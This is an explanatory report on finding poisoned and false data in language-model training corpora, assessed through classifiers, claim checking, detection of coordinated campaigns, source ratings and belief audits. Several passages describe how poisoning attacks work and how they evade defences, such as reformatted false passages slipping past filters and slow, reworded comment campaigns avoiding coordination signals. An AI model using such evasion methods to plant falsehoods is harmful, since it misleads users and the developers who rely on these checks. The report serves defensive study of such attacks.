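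*RAGuard* (2026) tests more directly whether text alone reveals a falsehood, using a BERT-based classifier trained to distinguish genuine documents from versions rewritten to contain false information. On Natural Questions, the classifier caught about 23% of the false versions, and about 85% of the documents it flagged were false. Given equal numbers of genuine and false documents, this implies a false-positive rate of roughly 4%. If the same rates applied to the billion-document corpus, the classifier would catch 57 of the 250 poisoned documents and flag 40 million clean ones. On a second dataset, it caught up to 49% of the false versions but also flagged about 27% of the genuine documents. A better classifier might catch more, so these results don't show how well true and false documents can be told apart by their text.

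Filters also struggled with smaller, more uniform training data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 harmless ones for training a model on mathematics. The poison contained no planted false facts because it was meant to make the model reveal other people's contributions. But it looked ordinary, as a plausible false page does.

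Furukawa and Oprea tested three anomaly detectors, CVDD, DATE and SIK, on the instructions alone, the responses alone, and both together. The highest F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, was 0.378 out of a possible 1, from CVDD on the responses. It caught 39% of the poisoned examples (recall), and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned (precision). Five of the nine combinations caught no poisoned examples.

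A language model that judged each example scored 0.024. Only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Flagging at random would have done slightly better, since about 2% of the data was poisoned. The model was told to assess relevance, safety and privacy, so the result doesn't show how well a model would detect false statements. Asking several models may not help much if they all rely on the same false documents. In a test by Mohanty and colleagues, three models from different companies agreed with one another 96% of the time and gave the adversary's answer about 99% of the time.

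In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that a hidden preference survived 11 data-level defences, and they recommend adding provenance checks and audits of the trained model.

### Poison that filters catch

Filters do much better against poison with an obvious pattern. Draganov and colleagues tested two of their defences on an existing dataset whose poisoned examples contained the invented word "BadMagick". A filter that looked for unusual word frequencies caught all of them without flagging any clean examples. A language model acting as judge also caught all of them, with a false-positive rate of 6%, although nobody had told it what to look for.

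The defence that Mohanty and colleagues built also worked well at first. It filters individual documents and then runs two more checks, and it cut the success rate of the unmodified PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1%. But much of this reduction depended on recognising the target question inside each false passage. When they changed the format of the passages but kept the false text, all 500 test documents got past the document filter. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a system with no defence.

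The most encouraging results are for collections that combine images and text. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that caught an average of 98.4% of the poison in 19 such collections, and at least 90% in each. Three rival filters averaged between 7.4% and 46.9%. A filter can partly check a picture and its caption against each other, which may be one reason this kind of data is easier to screen than a page of prose. TraceGuard also flagged 5.4% of clean examples. At that rate, it would flag 54 million of a billion clean examples, which a developer might be willing to delete but couldn't review.

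A false page with an obvious pattern can be easier to find than an altered file that nobody hashed. A stored hash helps only if the adversary couldn't change it. Someone who takes over a dataset's download page can replace both the file and the hash published beside it, so the altered file passes the check. A hash also doesn't help if the file was altered before anyone hashed it, as when a CT scan is changed on its way to the archive. The developer then has to look for evidence elsewhere, as with a false statement. But a tampered file once had a correct version that somebody may still have, whereas a page that was false when it was written has no correct version to recover.

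## Can a corpus be checked claim by claim?

Filters based on a page's wording tend to miss fluent falsehoods, so some researchers check the page's claims against outside evidence. In subjects such as medicine and geography, software can compare a page with partial records of known facts.

### From a page to a verdict

Suppose a page contains the sentence "Engineers found cracks in Mill Bridge, which opened in 1931, and closed it until spring." An automated check would go through five steps:

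1. Split the text into claims that can each be true or false alone. Here there are four: engineers found cracks, the bridge opened in 1931, engineers closed it, and the closure lasts until spring.
2. Identify the entities. Several towns may have a Mill Bridge, and "until spring" means little without the page's date.
3. Look up evidence in a reference, such as a database, an encyclopedia or a set of trusted documents.
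4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it unknown.
5. Keep the page, give it less weight in training, or remove it.

Researchers disagree on the possible verdicts in the fourth step. Among the medical datasets listed in *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025), HealthFC uses "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", while PubHealth also has "mixture" and "unproven". The treatment of unknown claims matters a lot, because no reference covers more than a fraction of what people write online.

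The fifth step is risky for long pages. If a checker wrongly rejects a share *q* of true claims, and its errors are independent, the chance that it rejects at least one claim on an accurate page with *n* claims is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If a checker wrongly rejects each true claim with probability *q* = 1%, independently of the others, an accurate page with *n* = 100 claims has a 63% chance of at least one rejection. A developer who deleted every page with a rejected claim would therefore lose most long, accurate pages. Cutting only the rejected claims would lose far less text. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a pipeline for fine-tuning data that removes incorrect claims from each document and merges the rest. The remaining text could still imply a deleted claim, though.

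### False medical articles in training

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of claim checking against poisoned data, reported in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*). To create the poisoned data, they used an OpenAI model to generate 50,000 articles containing harmful medical advice, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100. They mixed the articles at random with ordinary text during model training, without publishing them online.

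Alber and colleagues also looked at where an adversary could insert such articles in The Pile, a public training corpus. Most mentions of medical concepts came from PubMed, a library of biomedical research, which they considered hard to poison. But a significant share came from Common Crawl, where nobody reviews what people publish.

The researchers trained a clean model and six poisoned ones with 1.3 billion parameters, replacing 0.5% or 1% of the tokens. They then trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens at lower poison rates. The lowest rate that significantly increased harmful responses was 0.001%, which is about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 articles. That is close to the smallest amount that typically planted a false fact in *Believe It or Not*. A summary from NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, describes the targets as popular models "such as GPT-4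 and LlaMA 2", but the paper's supplement describes only the much smaller models that the researchers trained themselves.

To measure harm, the researchers gave each model short openings, such as a drug's name followed by "treatment" or "risks", and reviewers read hundreds of the completions. Tian and Rizoiu describe this as a blinded clinical review, so the reviewers didn't know which model had produced a passage. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8% at the lowest poison rate, but doesn't specify whether this means percentage points. It also calls the prompts adversarial, although they were phrases any patient might type.

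Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models performed about as well as the clean one on two tests of general language ability and five sets of medical questions. One likely reason is that the poison concerned only a few concepts, while a benchmark such as MedQA spreads its 1,273 test questions across all of medicine. The medical benchmarks are also multiple choice, so they don't show what a model would write in its own words. And models this small may have been guessing on many of the questions even without the poisoning.

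Three simple remedies also failed to reduce harmful responses significantly: instructing the model to follow evidence-based medicine, adding a relevant PubMed abstract to the prompt, and training the model further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on a chatbot.

### Screening with a knowledge graph

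Alber and colleagues then built a fact-checker to check what models wrote, not the training corpus. It compared claims with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triplets such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". They used a version of BIOS, a graph that an algorithm had compiled from PubMed, reduced to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets.

GPT-4 converted each passage into triplets. An embedding model then matched the terms in each triplet to the closest terms in the graph, so "lung cancer" would match "lung carcinoma". The screen treated the resulting triplet as true if the graph contained it and as false otherwise. It reversed the result for negative statements. For example, the graph has no triplet in which aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke, so the screen accepted the statement that aspirin does not treat it.

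The paper reports that the screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its sensitivity, or recall) and had an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures are consistent with the precision of 80.3% in the supplement:

F1 = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 ÷ (0.803 + 0.919) = 0.857

The review article gives the precision as 81.3%, which would make F1 86.3%, so that number is probably a misprint.

The supplement also reports that 78.1% of the screen's verdicts were correct. Combining this with precision and recall gives the approximate results for every 1,000 passages:

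| Passages | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (715) | 657 | 58 |
| Harmless (285) | 161 | 124 |

The screen therefore flagged about 56% of harmless passages. Because more than 70% of the test passages were harmful, a program that flagged everything would have scored an F1 of 83%. The high headline scores are weak evidence that the screen can tell good medical text from bad.

The same problem appeared when the researchers tried a weaker reference, UMLS, a medical vocabulary that contained only about 11% of the true relationships they tested. Recall was even higher, at 94.5%, because the check rejected nearly everything, including roughly 92% of harmless passages by the same calculation.

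The lookup itself reached an F1 of 99.3% when the researchers tested it on triplets taken directly from the graph alongside scrambled ones. Most of the errors therefore came from turning prose into triplets or from true relationships that the graph lacked. With manual extraction, the implied false-positive rate fell to about 22%, though that test seems to have used a different mix of passages.

### Moving the screen to the corpus

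If its error rates stayed the same, the same screen would delete more than half of the harmless medical text in a training corpus. If one passage in 100,000 were poisoned, only about one in 60,000 flagged passages would actually be poisoned. False alarms do more harm here than in a chatbot's answers, where a doctor can ignore an unnecessary warning, because a model can't be trained on text that the developer has deleted.

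The error rates would probably change too, because many of the case reports and animal studies in a corpus describe relationships that a graph of established medicine would not include. Checking PubMed articles against a graph built from PubMed would also be partly circular.

One advantage of screening the corpus is that the developer does it once, whereas an output screen has to run on every answer. Another is that it happens before the model learns anything. An output screen can't catch a false belief that affects a decision without appearing in the text, as happened in Tian and Rizoiu's game.

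### Fact-checking on larger collections

No published study appears to have checked every claim in a pretraining corpus. The closest work checks a sample of claims, or searches a large corpus for evidence on questions whose answers are already known.

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, looked for claims in Wikipedia that other parts of Wikipedia contradict. Their system, CLAIRE, repeatedly searches for evidence and scores how likely each claim is to be inconsistent. On a balanced selection of difficult claims, it was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 59% for always answering "consistent". A simpler method that searched once and asked a model for a verdict was right 69.0% of the time, so the extra searching made little difference.

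Splitting text into claims also introduced errors. Semnani and colleagues selected 1,880 possibly contradictory claims that GPT-4o had extracted, and human annotators kept only 955 after checking whether each faithfully reflected its source. Extraction errors were probably overrepresented in this sample, since a garbled claim is more likely to contradict something. The system worked better as an aid to people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with it than without.

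In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) searched Common Crawl for documents containing keywords from exam questions, then asked GPT-5-mini whether each document supported or refuted the known answer. For medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents supported the answer, 0.23 refuted it and about 25.5 did neither. The ratios were similar for astronomy and college biology, and no documents refuted the answers on world religions.

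The researchers call this a very brief study, and exam questions tend to avoid disputed subjects. They mainly argue that, with enough computing power, training on the whole crawl works better than filtering it. But they make an exception for false statements, such as a wrong capital for France, which they expect a model to learn if it sees enough of them. Their argument would therefore allow a check that removed false claims, as long as it didn't also delete half the accurate pages.

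Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, used keyword searches to find documents in three open corpora that were relevant to 12 disputed medical claims, such as the supposed link between vaccines and autism. They sampled the results to estimate what share supported each claim, and they describe that share as "non-negligible". This method can estimate how widespread a known falsehood is, but it won't find one that nobody thought to search for.

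### The cost of checking a billion documents

Having a small model label each page once takes the least compute. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes labelling 23.6 billion web documents by subject, type and quality, including "technical correctness", in about 90,000 GPU-hours, or about 3,800 per billion documents. The model doesn't look up any evidence, so the correctness label reflects only how correct a page seems.

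Extracting information takes more work per page. *TaxCE* (2026), which describes a system for organising large document collections, reports processing a million documents in under 10 hours on one mid-range GPU. Extraction by models with 3 to 4 billion parameters took about 80% of that time. At that rate, extraction from a billion documents would take about 8,000 GPU-hours. Listing every claim would take longer, because the model would have to write much more text.

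Verification costs far more. Semnani and colleagues obtained 89,300 claims from 10,000 encyclopedia passages of 100 to 320 characters, or about nine claims per passage. At that density, a 1,000-token web page would contain well over 100 claims, but ordinary pages are less dense, so the estimate below assumes 100. It also assumes that the checker reads 3,000 tokens of evidence per claim, at an illustrative price of 10 cents per million tokens.

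| Task | Work for one billion documents | Assumed price | Total | Per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label each page without evidence | 3,800 GPU-hours | $2 an hour | $7,600 | under $0.00001 |
| Extract key information | 8,000 GPU-hours | $1 an hour | $8,000 | under $0.00001 |
| Verify 100 claims per page | 300 trillion tokens | $0.10 per million | $30 million | $0.03 |

The checker would read 300 tokens of evidence for every token in the corpus. A large developer might be able to afford this, but not the human review of the claims it flagged. When Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 random claims from Wikipedia, it flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those. At the same rate, 100 billion claims would produce about 6 billion flags.

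### Claims that a reference can't settle

A new drug will be missing from any graph built before its approval. The rule that Alber and colleagues used would mark every true statement about its benefits as false. A rule that accepted unknown claims would also accept false statements about the drug. Reversing the verdict for negative statements would make the screen accept a false denial of any side effect not yet in the graph.

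Contested questions pose a different problem, because a checker can treat disagreement as error. Alber and colleagues compared their screen with GPT-4, which they instructed to answer "False" whenever a medical question was still under debate. A developer who filtered by that rule would remove both sides of a scientific dispute. Semnani and colleagues found that their systems sometimes mistook legitimate disagreement between scholars for an error, or treated two people's conflicting beliefs as a contradiction.

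Some languages also have far fewer references to check claims against. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) reports that most published fact-checks are in English, followed by Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian. The vocabulary in BIOS is English and Chinese. A checker could use translation to test a Somali page about drug doses against English sources, but those sources probably wouldn't cover a bridge in a Somali town.

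### Errors in the reference itself

The reference used to check a corpus can also be wrong. Semnani and colleagues checked random claims and estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in Wikipedia. A checker that relied on only one of two conflicting articles could reject true claims that agreed with the other.

An adversary could also introduce errors deliberately. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether machine-generated text could corrupt the knowledge graphs that researchers build from medical papers. If a false paper's claim gets into such a graph, the screen will approve pages that repeat it and may reject pages that contradict it, which is worse than having no screen. An older copy of the reference protects against recent poisoning but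 misses more new facts.

### True sentences that mislead

Suppose Mill Bridge closed in March and reopened a week later. In June, an adversary publishes a page stating that engineers closed the bridge in March, that they had found cracks, and that the detour takes 20 minutes. All three statements are true, so each would pass a check against a perfect reference. But the page leaves out the reopening, so a reader will probably conclude that the bridge is still closed.

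To find an omission, the checker would need to know which facts the page ought to include, because the missing fact isn't among the claims being checked. For a page about a medicine, a developer could list the serious side effects and flag any page that praises the medicine without mentioning them, but this would also flag many innocent pages. A whole collection can also mislead by omission. If an adversary republishes every successful trial of a drug and none of the failures, the collection is misleading even though each page may be complete and accurate.

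None of the experiments cited here tested omission directly. The closest is Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire study, where a checker could have caught the false wording about arrests. If the passages had instead accurately listed 24 charges and omitted every other cause of the fires, the checker would have had no false claim to reject.

### Checking only high-stakes topics

A developer could check only some subjects, such as medicine, where false claims about drug interactions or poison treatment can kill people and the references are better than those for local news. If 1% of a billion pages concerned medicine, verifying all their claims would cost about $300,000 on the assumptions above, and labels like those in *Essential-Web v1.0* would help to find the pages cheaply. But the checks could still produce around 60 million flags, too many for people to review.

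Starting from a list of important facts is more practical. Experts might write 1,000 statements about drug doses and interactions, and a model could read every page that mentions the relevant terms and look for contradictions. If each statement matched 100,000 pages of 1,000 tokens, the model would read 100 billion tokens, which would cost about $10,000 at the same assumed price. The model would have to read every match, because if 250 of the 100,000 pages were planted, a random sample of 500 would contain only about one of them. People would review only the apparent contradictions, and the list would be short enough for experts to keep accurate and up to date.

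This makes claim checking practical for the facts on the list, though nobody seems to have measured how many planted pages it would find. Keyword searches will miss some paraphrases, and an adversary can choose a subject that the experts left out. Checking these facts is still a better use of effort than screening a whole corpus, because errors about them are the most dangerous and the reference for them is the most reliable. It would not catch a false report on Mill Bridge, but a developer is unlikely to have a reference for that anyway.

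## Can sources and timing reveal a coordinated campaign?

A developer may have nothing to check a single page against when it says Mill Bridge is closed, but an adversary who wants a model to learn that claim usually needs many such pages. If 60 sites with the same owner report the closure within two days, in nearly identical sentences, the pattern is suspicious even though no single page is. To find such a pattern, a developer needs records that curation often discards, such as who hosted a page and when a crawler first fetched it.

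### Traces that a campaign leaves

| Signal | Records a corpus builder must keep | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared phrases | Every copy's text or fingerprint, with its address | Quotations and press releases |
| Translated copies | Embeddings that work across languages | Ordinary translation |
| Clusters of paraphrases | Each document's embedding and cluster number | Many people writing about one event |
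| Common ownership or hosting | Registration records and server addresses at crawl time | Newspaper chains and cheap shared hosting |
| Bursts of publication | Date of first capture, and the date printed on the page | Breaking news |
| Edits just before a snapshot | Edit history, account names and copying times | Chance |
| New comments on old pages | Earlier captures, with comments stored separately | Renewed interest in the page |

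Developers already look for shared wording when they remove near-duplicates. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a standard method called MinHash. The software breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences, applies 112 hash functions to them and keeps the lowest value from each function. It then splits the 112 values into 14 groups of eight, and two documents match if they agree on all eight values in any group. If *s* is the proportion of their combined five-word sequences that the two documents share, then

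*P*(match) = 1 − (1 − *s*^8)^14

Two documents match 92% of the time if they share 80% of their sequences, about 5% of the time if they share 50%, and about once in seven million if they share 10%. Thorough paraphrases and translations will therefore go undetected. Searching directly for long shared passages catches more partial copies, as Waight and colleagues showed when they found scripted Chinese news on sites that no list of state media would have included.

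Embeddings can find copies that have been reworded. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes a method that clusters documents by their embeddings, then deletes any document that is too close to another in its cluster. Together with MinHash, the method removed about 80% of a collection of web pages on manufacturing. A developer looking for a campaign would need to record which documents were in each cluster before deleting duplicates, because the remaining documents don't show how many sites carried the text. Embeddings mostly capture subject matter, so a cluster can also contain true and false reports by people with no connection to one another.

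Registration records and server addresses can link sites that share no text. They change over time, so the curator has to save them during the crawl. They are weak evidence on their own, because thousands of unrelated small sites may use one hosting company's server.

Publication dates are unreliable because a site's owner can put any date on a page. The crawler's record of when it fetched the page is harder to fake, but it shows only that the page existed by that time. With a monthly crawl, a developer often can't tell whether two pages appeared in the same hour or three weeks apart.

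The timing of Wikipedia edits can be much more revealing. With two snapshots a month, an edit made at a random time has about a 1 in 730 chance of falling in the half hour before the software copies that article. If an account made three edits at random times, the chance that all three would fall in such windows is about 1 in 390 million.

### From signals to groups of sites

Social media researchers have developed ways to combine these signals, based on the assumption that independent users rarely behave in very similar ways. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) compares Twitter accounts on five behaviours: resharing the same posts, sharing the same links, using the same hashtags, quickly resharing posts from the same account, and writing similar text. For each behaviour, the researchers list what every account shared, give rare items more weight, and draw a network with strong links between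 similar accounts.

A corpus builder could do the same with websites. A common weighting scheme gives an item that appears on *d* of *N* sites a weight of log(*N*/*d*). Among 50 million sites, a phrase found on five million would have a weight of 2.3, and a phrase found on only 50 would have a weight of 13.8. Sharing a rare phrase would therefore link two sites much more strongly than sharing a common one.

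*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes a network in which repeated joint behaviour can strengthen a link, and software then searches for tightly connected groups. It also warns that visible ties such as friendships may not be enough to reveal a covert campaign, because the people behind it try to hide their connections. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't expect campaign sites to link to one another.

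These methods are better at finding coordination than at explaining it. According to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025), researchers have had only limited success in telling authentic coordination, such as an activist campaign, from the inauthentic kind. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) notes that a major event can lead unconnected people to post similar things at the same time.

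### Five witnesses or five hundred copies

Knowing which sites belong together matters even if nobody can establish why, because copies don't add evidence in the way that independent reports do. Suppose a source is three times as likely to report that Mill Bridge is closed when it is closed as when it is open. Each independent report then multiplies the odds of a closure by three, so after *k* independent reports

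odds after = odds before × 3^*k*

The table starts from odds of 1 to 1,000, or a probability of about 0.1%.

| Reports of a closure | Odds multiplied by | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent sources | 243 | 19.5% |
| 500 copies of one source, counted as one | 3 | 0.3% |
| 7 copies, wrongly counted as independent | 2,187 | 68.6% |
| 10 copies, wrongly counted as independent | 59,049 | 98.3% |
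| 500 copies, wrongly counted as independent | about 4 × 10^238 | practically 100% |

A closure is still unlikely after reports from five independent witnesses, but a developer who mistakes seven copies of a report for independent witnesses would conclude that it is more likely than not. If an adversary controls the original source and would publish the claim whether or not it was true, even the first report provides no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.1%.

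Language models seem to treat repeated text as additional evidence when they read conflicting documents. *Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 models on pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event. Most models preferred a table from a government office to one from a social media user. When the user's table appeared twice, all 13 preferred the user's version. Repetition shifted preferences toward that version by an average of 33.9 points when the two copies named different users and 30.0 points when they named the same one. When a single table named both users, the shift was only 6.2 points. The models responded mostly to repeated text and much less to the number of sources. Further training reduced this bias by up to 79% in one small model. The experiment used prompts, so it doesn't show how repeated text affects a model during pretraining.

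Some pretraining pipelines deliberately give repeated text more weight. *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection covering more than 1,000 languages, removes near-duplicates but records how many there were. Its developers noticed that pages with a moderate number of copies were often better than pages with none or with very many, so they repeated some documents up to ten times in training. They set the number of repeats according to how often their filters rejected documents with the same number of copies. Models trained on this data performed better. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese, also gives more weight to documents with more copies, but caps the weight for very large groups of copies.

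An adversary whose article had a moderate number of copies could benefit from either policy, though neither project tested this. The records they keep would also help a defender. *Fine PT-PT Web* lets users keep every copy, along with its group's number and size. A developer could then check whether the copies came from unrelated sites over several years or from one owner in a week.

### Estimating sources and claims together

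A developer rarely knows in advance which sources are reliable or which copy from others. Truth-discovery methods estimate this from the claims themselves. They start with a guess at the true answers, rate each source by how often it agrees with those answers, use the ratings to improve the answers, and repeat.

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) illustrates the problem of copying with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about all five. Two others copy from a third and introduce a few errors, and together these three outvote the accurate source on three of the researchers. A vote that ignores the two copiers gets four answers right. The accurate source agrees with the winning answers more often than the other remaining sources do, so the method gives it more weight and gets the fifth right too.

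To find copiers, Dong and colleagues look for shared mistakes. Independent sources often agree on the truth, but they seldom choose the same wrong answer. Let *ε* be the chance that an independent source is wrong, *n* the number of possible wrong answers, and *c* the chance that a copier takes a given answer from the other source. Each comparison between two sources then multiplies the odds that one copies the other, by an amount that follows from their formulas:

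- same wrong answer: 1 − *c* + *cn*/*ε*
- same right answer: 1 − *c* + *c*/(1 − *ε*)
- different answers: 1 − *c*

Suppose sources are wrong on 20% of items (*ε*), each item has 10 possible false values (*n*), and a copier takes 80% of its values from the other source (*c*). Each shared error then multiplies the odds of copying by 40.2, each shared true value by 1.2, and each disagreement by 0.2. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000, three shared errors would raise the probability of copying to 98.5%, but one would raise it only to 3.9%. Sites that share a single planted claim and otherwise publish their own material would probably escape detection, especially since every disagreement between them lowers the odds.

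Once the method finds that a source copies from *d* others, it reduces that source's vote to (1 − *c*)^*d*. The copier keeps a partial vote because it may have checked some answers for itself. If the method links each of 499 copies only to the original, the group of 500 still has about 101 votes. If it links every pair, the group has about 1.25. A defence that detects only some of the links can therefore leave a large campaign with a lot of influence.

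These methods can fail completely when one adversary controls most of the sources on a subject. They assume that an independent source is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. If an adversary runs seven of the ten sites that discuss Mill Bridge and the method fails to link them, it will accept their claim that the bridge is closed and rate those seven sites as accurate. The three honest sites will then appear to share an error, so the method may treat them as copying from one another and reduce their votes further. A similar failure occurs on a small scale in Dong and colleagues' example, where two of the three linked sources look the most accurate until the method corrects for copying.

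Evidence from outside the documents can help reveal coordinated sources. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes methods that use Twitter's records of who follows and reshares whom to estimate which users depend on each other. Ownership and hosting records could be used in the same way for websites. Methods that rely on the documents alone may remain vulnerable to coordinated campaigns. For example, *CrEst* (2025) measures how much the documents a model reads while answering differ from one another, and uses this to estimate their credibility. It improved accuracy by up to 26.86% without human ratings, but a large group of similar false documents might distort its estimates.

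### Ratings for sources

A developer could instead use outside ratings to give less weight to sites that experts distrust. Such ratings cover very few sites. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) used expert scores for 11,520 domains, while their monthly maps of the web contain 45 to 51 million domains. They trained models to predict the missing scores from each domain's text and links, and from how these changed over time. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the models' average error for December 2024.

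| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Guess the average score every time | 0.167 |
| Give GPT-5-mini the domain name | 0.162 |
| Existing method using features of the link network | 0.145 |
| New model using links only | 0.128 |
| New model using text only | 0.118 |
| New model using text and links | 0.111 |
| The same, averaged over several months | 0.107 |

The paper's abstract compares an error of 0.107 with one of 0.162, but 0.162 is barely better than guessing the average. The error was about a quarter lower than that of the best existing method. Using data from several months made little difference, although this test measured general credibility, and a sudden campaign might be easier to detect from changes over time.

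Kondrup and colleagues also trained a classifier to label domains as credible or not, and it reached 85% accuracy. Most of its labels came from lists used to study phishing sites, and fewer than 5,000 came from lists of misinformation sites. A classifier trained on the misinformation labels alone scored 47.1% on the full test set, below the 53% it would get by always giving the same answer. The 85% figure is therefore weak evidence that the classifier can recognise sites that publish false news.

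Expert ratings have their own biases. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes Media Bias/Fact Check, which researchers often use, as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. Ratings also apply to whole sites, so a planted comment on a respected newspaper's website would receive the newspaper's score.

Another option is to label each document with its source and let the model learn which sources to trust. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of chatbots from two named sources that disagreed. Other examples in the training data agreed with one source more often, and the models learned to repeat that source's answers. For this to work on a web corpus, the corpus would have to contain similar evidence about which sources are right, and an adversary could try to supply false evidence.

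Experiments with source labels in pretraining have mostly measured general ability. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), a model trained with a web address before every document averaged 50.3 across ten tests, compared with 56.4 for one whose training included 10% documents without addresses. Users don't normally begin a question with a web address, which may explain the difference. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, using artificial data, that such labels improved results on long prompts but worsened them on short ones. No published experiment appears to show that source labels protect a pretrained model from planted falsehoods.

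Existing models make little use of a source's reputation, even when a prompt names the source. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models changed their answers after a user told them what a source had claimed. The size of the change correlated at only 0.089 with the source's professional rating, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at taking the source's rating into account. When researchers asked models to rate each source first, those ratings correlated at 0.41 with the professional ones, so the models had some information about the sources. They may also have given the claims less weight because they had only the user's word for what the source had said.

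### Comments and successive crawls

A rating for the whole site is little help against planted comments. Graf and colleagues suggest three defences against them, but didn't test any.

One option is to treat comments separately, so that they aren't automatically kept or discarded with the rest of the page. A developer could remove them before extracting the text, or filter them by quality or age. Removing every comment would be simple but would delete useful corrections and answers from readers. Both approaches require software that can find comments on sites with very different layouts.

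Graf and colleagues also suggest flagging pages that accept anonymous posts, or giving them less weight. The developer would have to record whether each page had an open comment form, because plain text doesn't show this. The approach would penalise a good article for what strangers might write beneath it, and would miss comments from adversaries who create accounts.

Their third proposal is to compare captures of the same page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Suppose a page about bridge repairs gained four comments in 2016, none for the next nine years, and then one reporting that Mill Bridge is closed. The new comment could easily have come from a helpful local resident. If 300 other old pages gained similar comments in the same month, a campaign would be much more likely, but the developer would see this pattern only by comparing the new comments with one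 another.

A page that appears in only one crawl has no earlier capture to compare it with. Only 49% of the domains in the study by Kondrup and colleagues appeared in all three monthly maps, and the share of individual pages with a full history may well be lower. In the same study, 26% of domains recurred with changed content, so a system that flagged every change would flag many ordinary updates.

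### The cost of suspecting coordination

News agencies produce almost every sign of a coordinated campaign. Hundreds of newspapers, many with the same owner, may print the same agency story within an hour. An honest network can also spread a falsehood. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention two false stories that spread across many sources, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

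A developer can limit the harm from false alarms by counting a suspicious group of pages as one source instead of deleting it. A news agency story reprinted by many sites then stays in the corpus once, and nobody has to decide whether the copying was innocent. Suppose 500 linked pages falsely say that Mill Bridge is closed and 40 independent pages say that it is open. A model that reproduced these frequencies would answer "closed" 93% of the time. Counting the 500 pages as one would reduce that to 2.4%. But if the 40 pages all repeated one council notice, they would count as one too, leaving one source on each side.

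Small outlets and languages lose the most from rules that reward independent confirmation. A village newspaper may be the only source for most of what it reports. It may also go unrated, because Kondrup and colleagues by default drop domains with fewer than three links. In 70% of the language and script combinations in *FineWeb2*, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Requiring five independent sources in those languages would remove most of the little text that comes from elsewhere.

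A patient adversary can also avoid many of the signals. Getting 250 comments into a corpus would require posting roughly 6,300, which is fewer than nine a day over two years. A language model could word each one differently, and the comments would sit on other people's sites, so hosting records would not help identify them. Because the adversary still has to repeat the same claim, a developer could group pages by claim and look for obscure ones that steadily gain new sources. This would also flag true discoveries, which spread in the same way.

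## What can be found by examining the trained model?

Even if a poisoning campaign leaves few traces in the corpus, it must change the model to succeed. A developer can look for that change directly, without first finding 250 poisoned pages among a billion. This is difficult because a large model can answer questions on almost any subject, too many to test them all.

### Asking about facts

A belief audit starts with a list of facts that the auditor has already verified. The auditor asks the model about each one in many wordings and several languages, with web search switched off so that the answers come from training. Because a model can give a false answer and still make the right decision, or the reverse, the audit also needs tasks that depend on the fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses several kinds, which an auditor could adapt to Mill Bridge:

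- **A practical task:** plan a delivery route through the town.
- **A consequence:** explain how the state of the bridge affects shops on the far bank.
- **An estimate:** work out how many vehicles cross the river each day.
- **A true premise:** ask which lane to use on the bridge, so that a model trained to treat it as closed has to contradict the question.
- **Push-back:** ask whether the model is sure, then tell it that authoritative sources disagree.

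Clean models make mistakes too, so the auditor puts the same questions to a second model. Suppose the new model gives the false answer that the bridge is closed 9 times out of 20, and the comparison model gives it once out of 20. If both models were equally likely to give it, the new model would account for nine or more of the ten false answers only about once in 240 cases. That is good evidence about one bridge, but an audit of 100,000 facts could produce as many as 400 such gaps by chance.

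The best comparison is a matched control, but training one is far too expensive for a large model. An earlier checkpoint from the same training run costs nothing extra, but developers shuffle their data, so that checkpoint has probably already been trained on some of the poison. A previous model trained on an older crawl is more useful if the campaign began after that crawl, although some of its answers will differ only because the world has changed.

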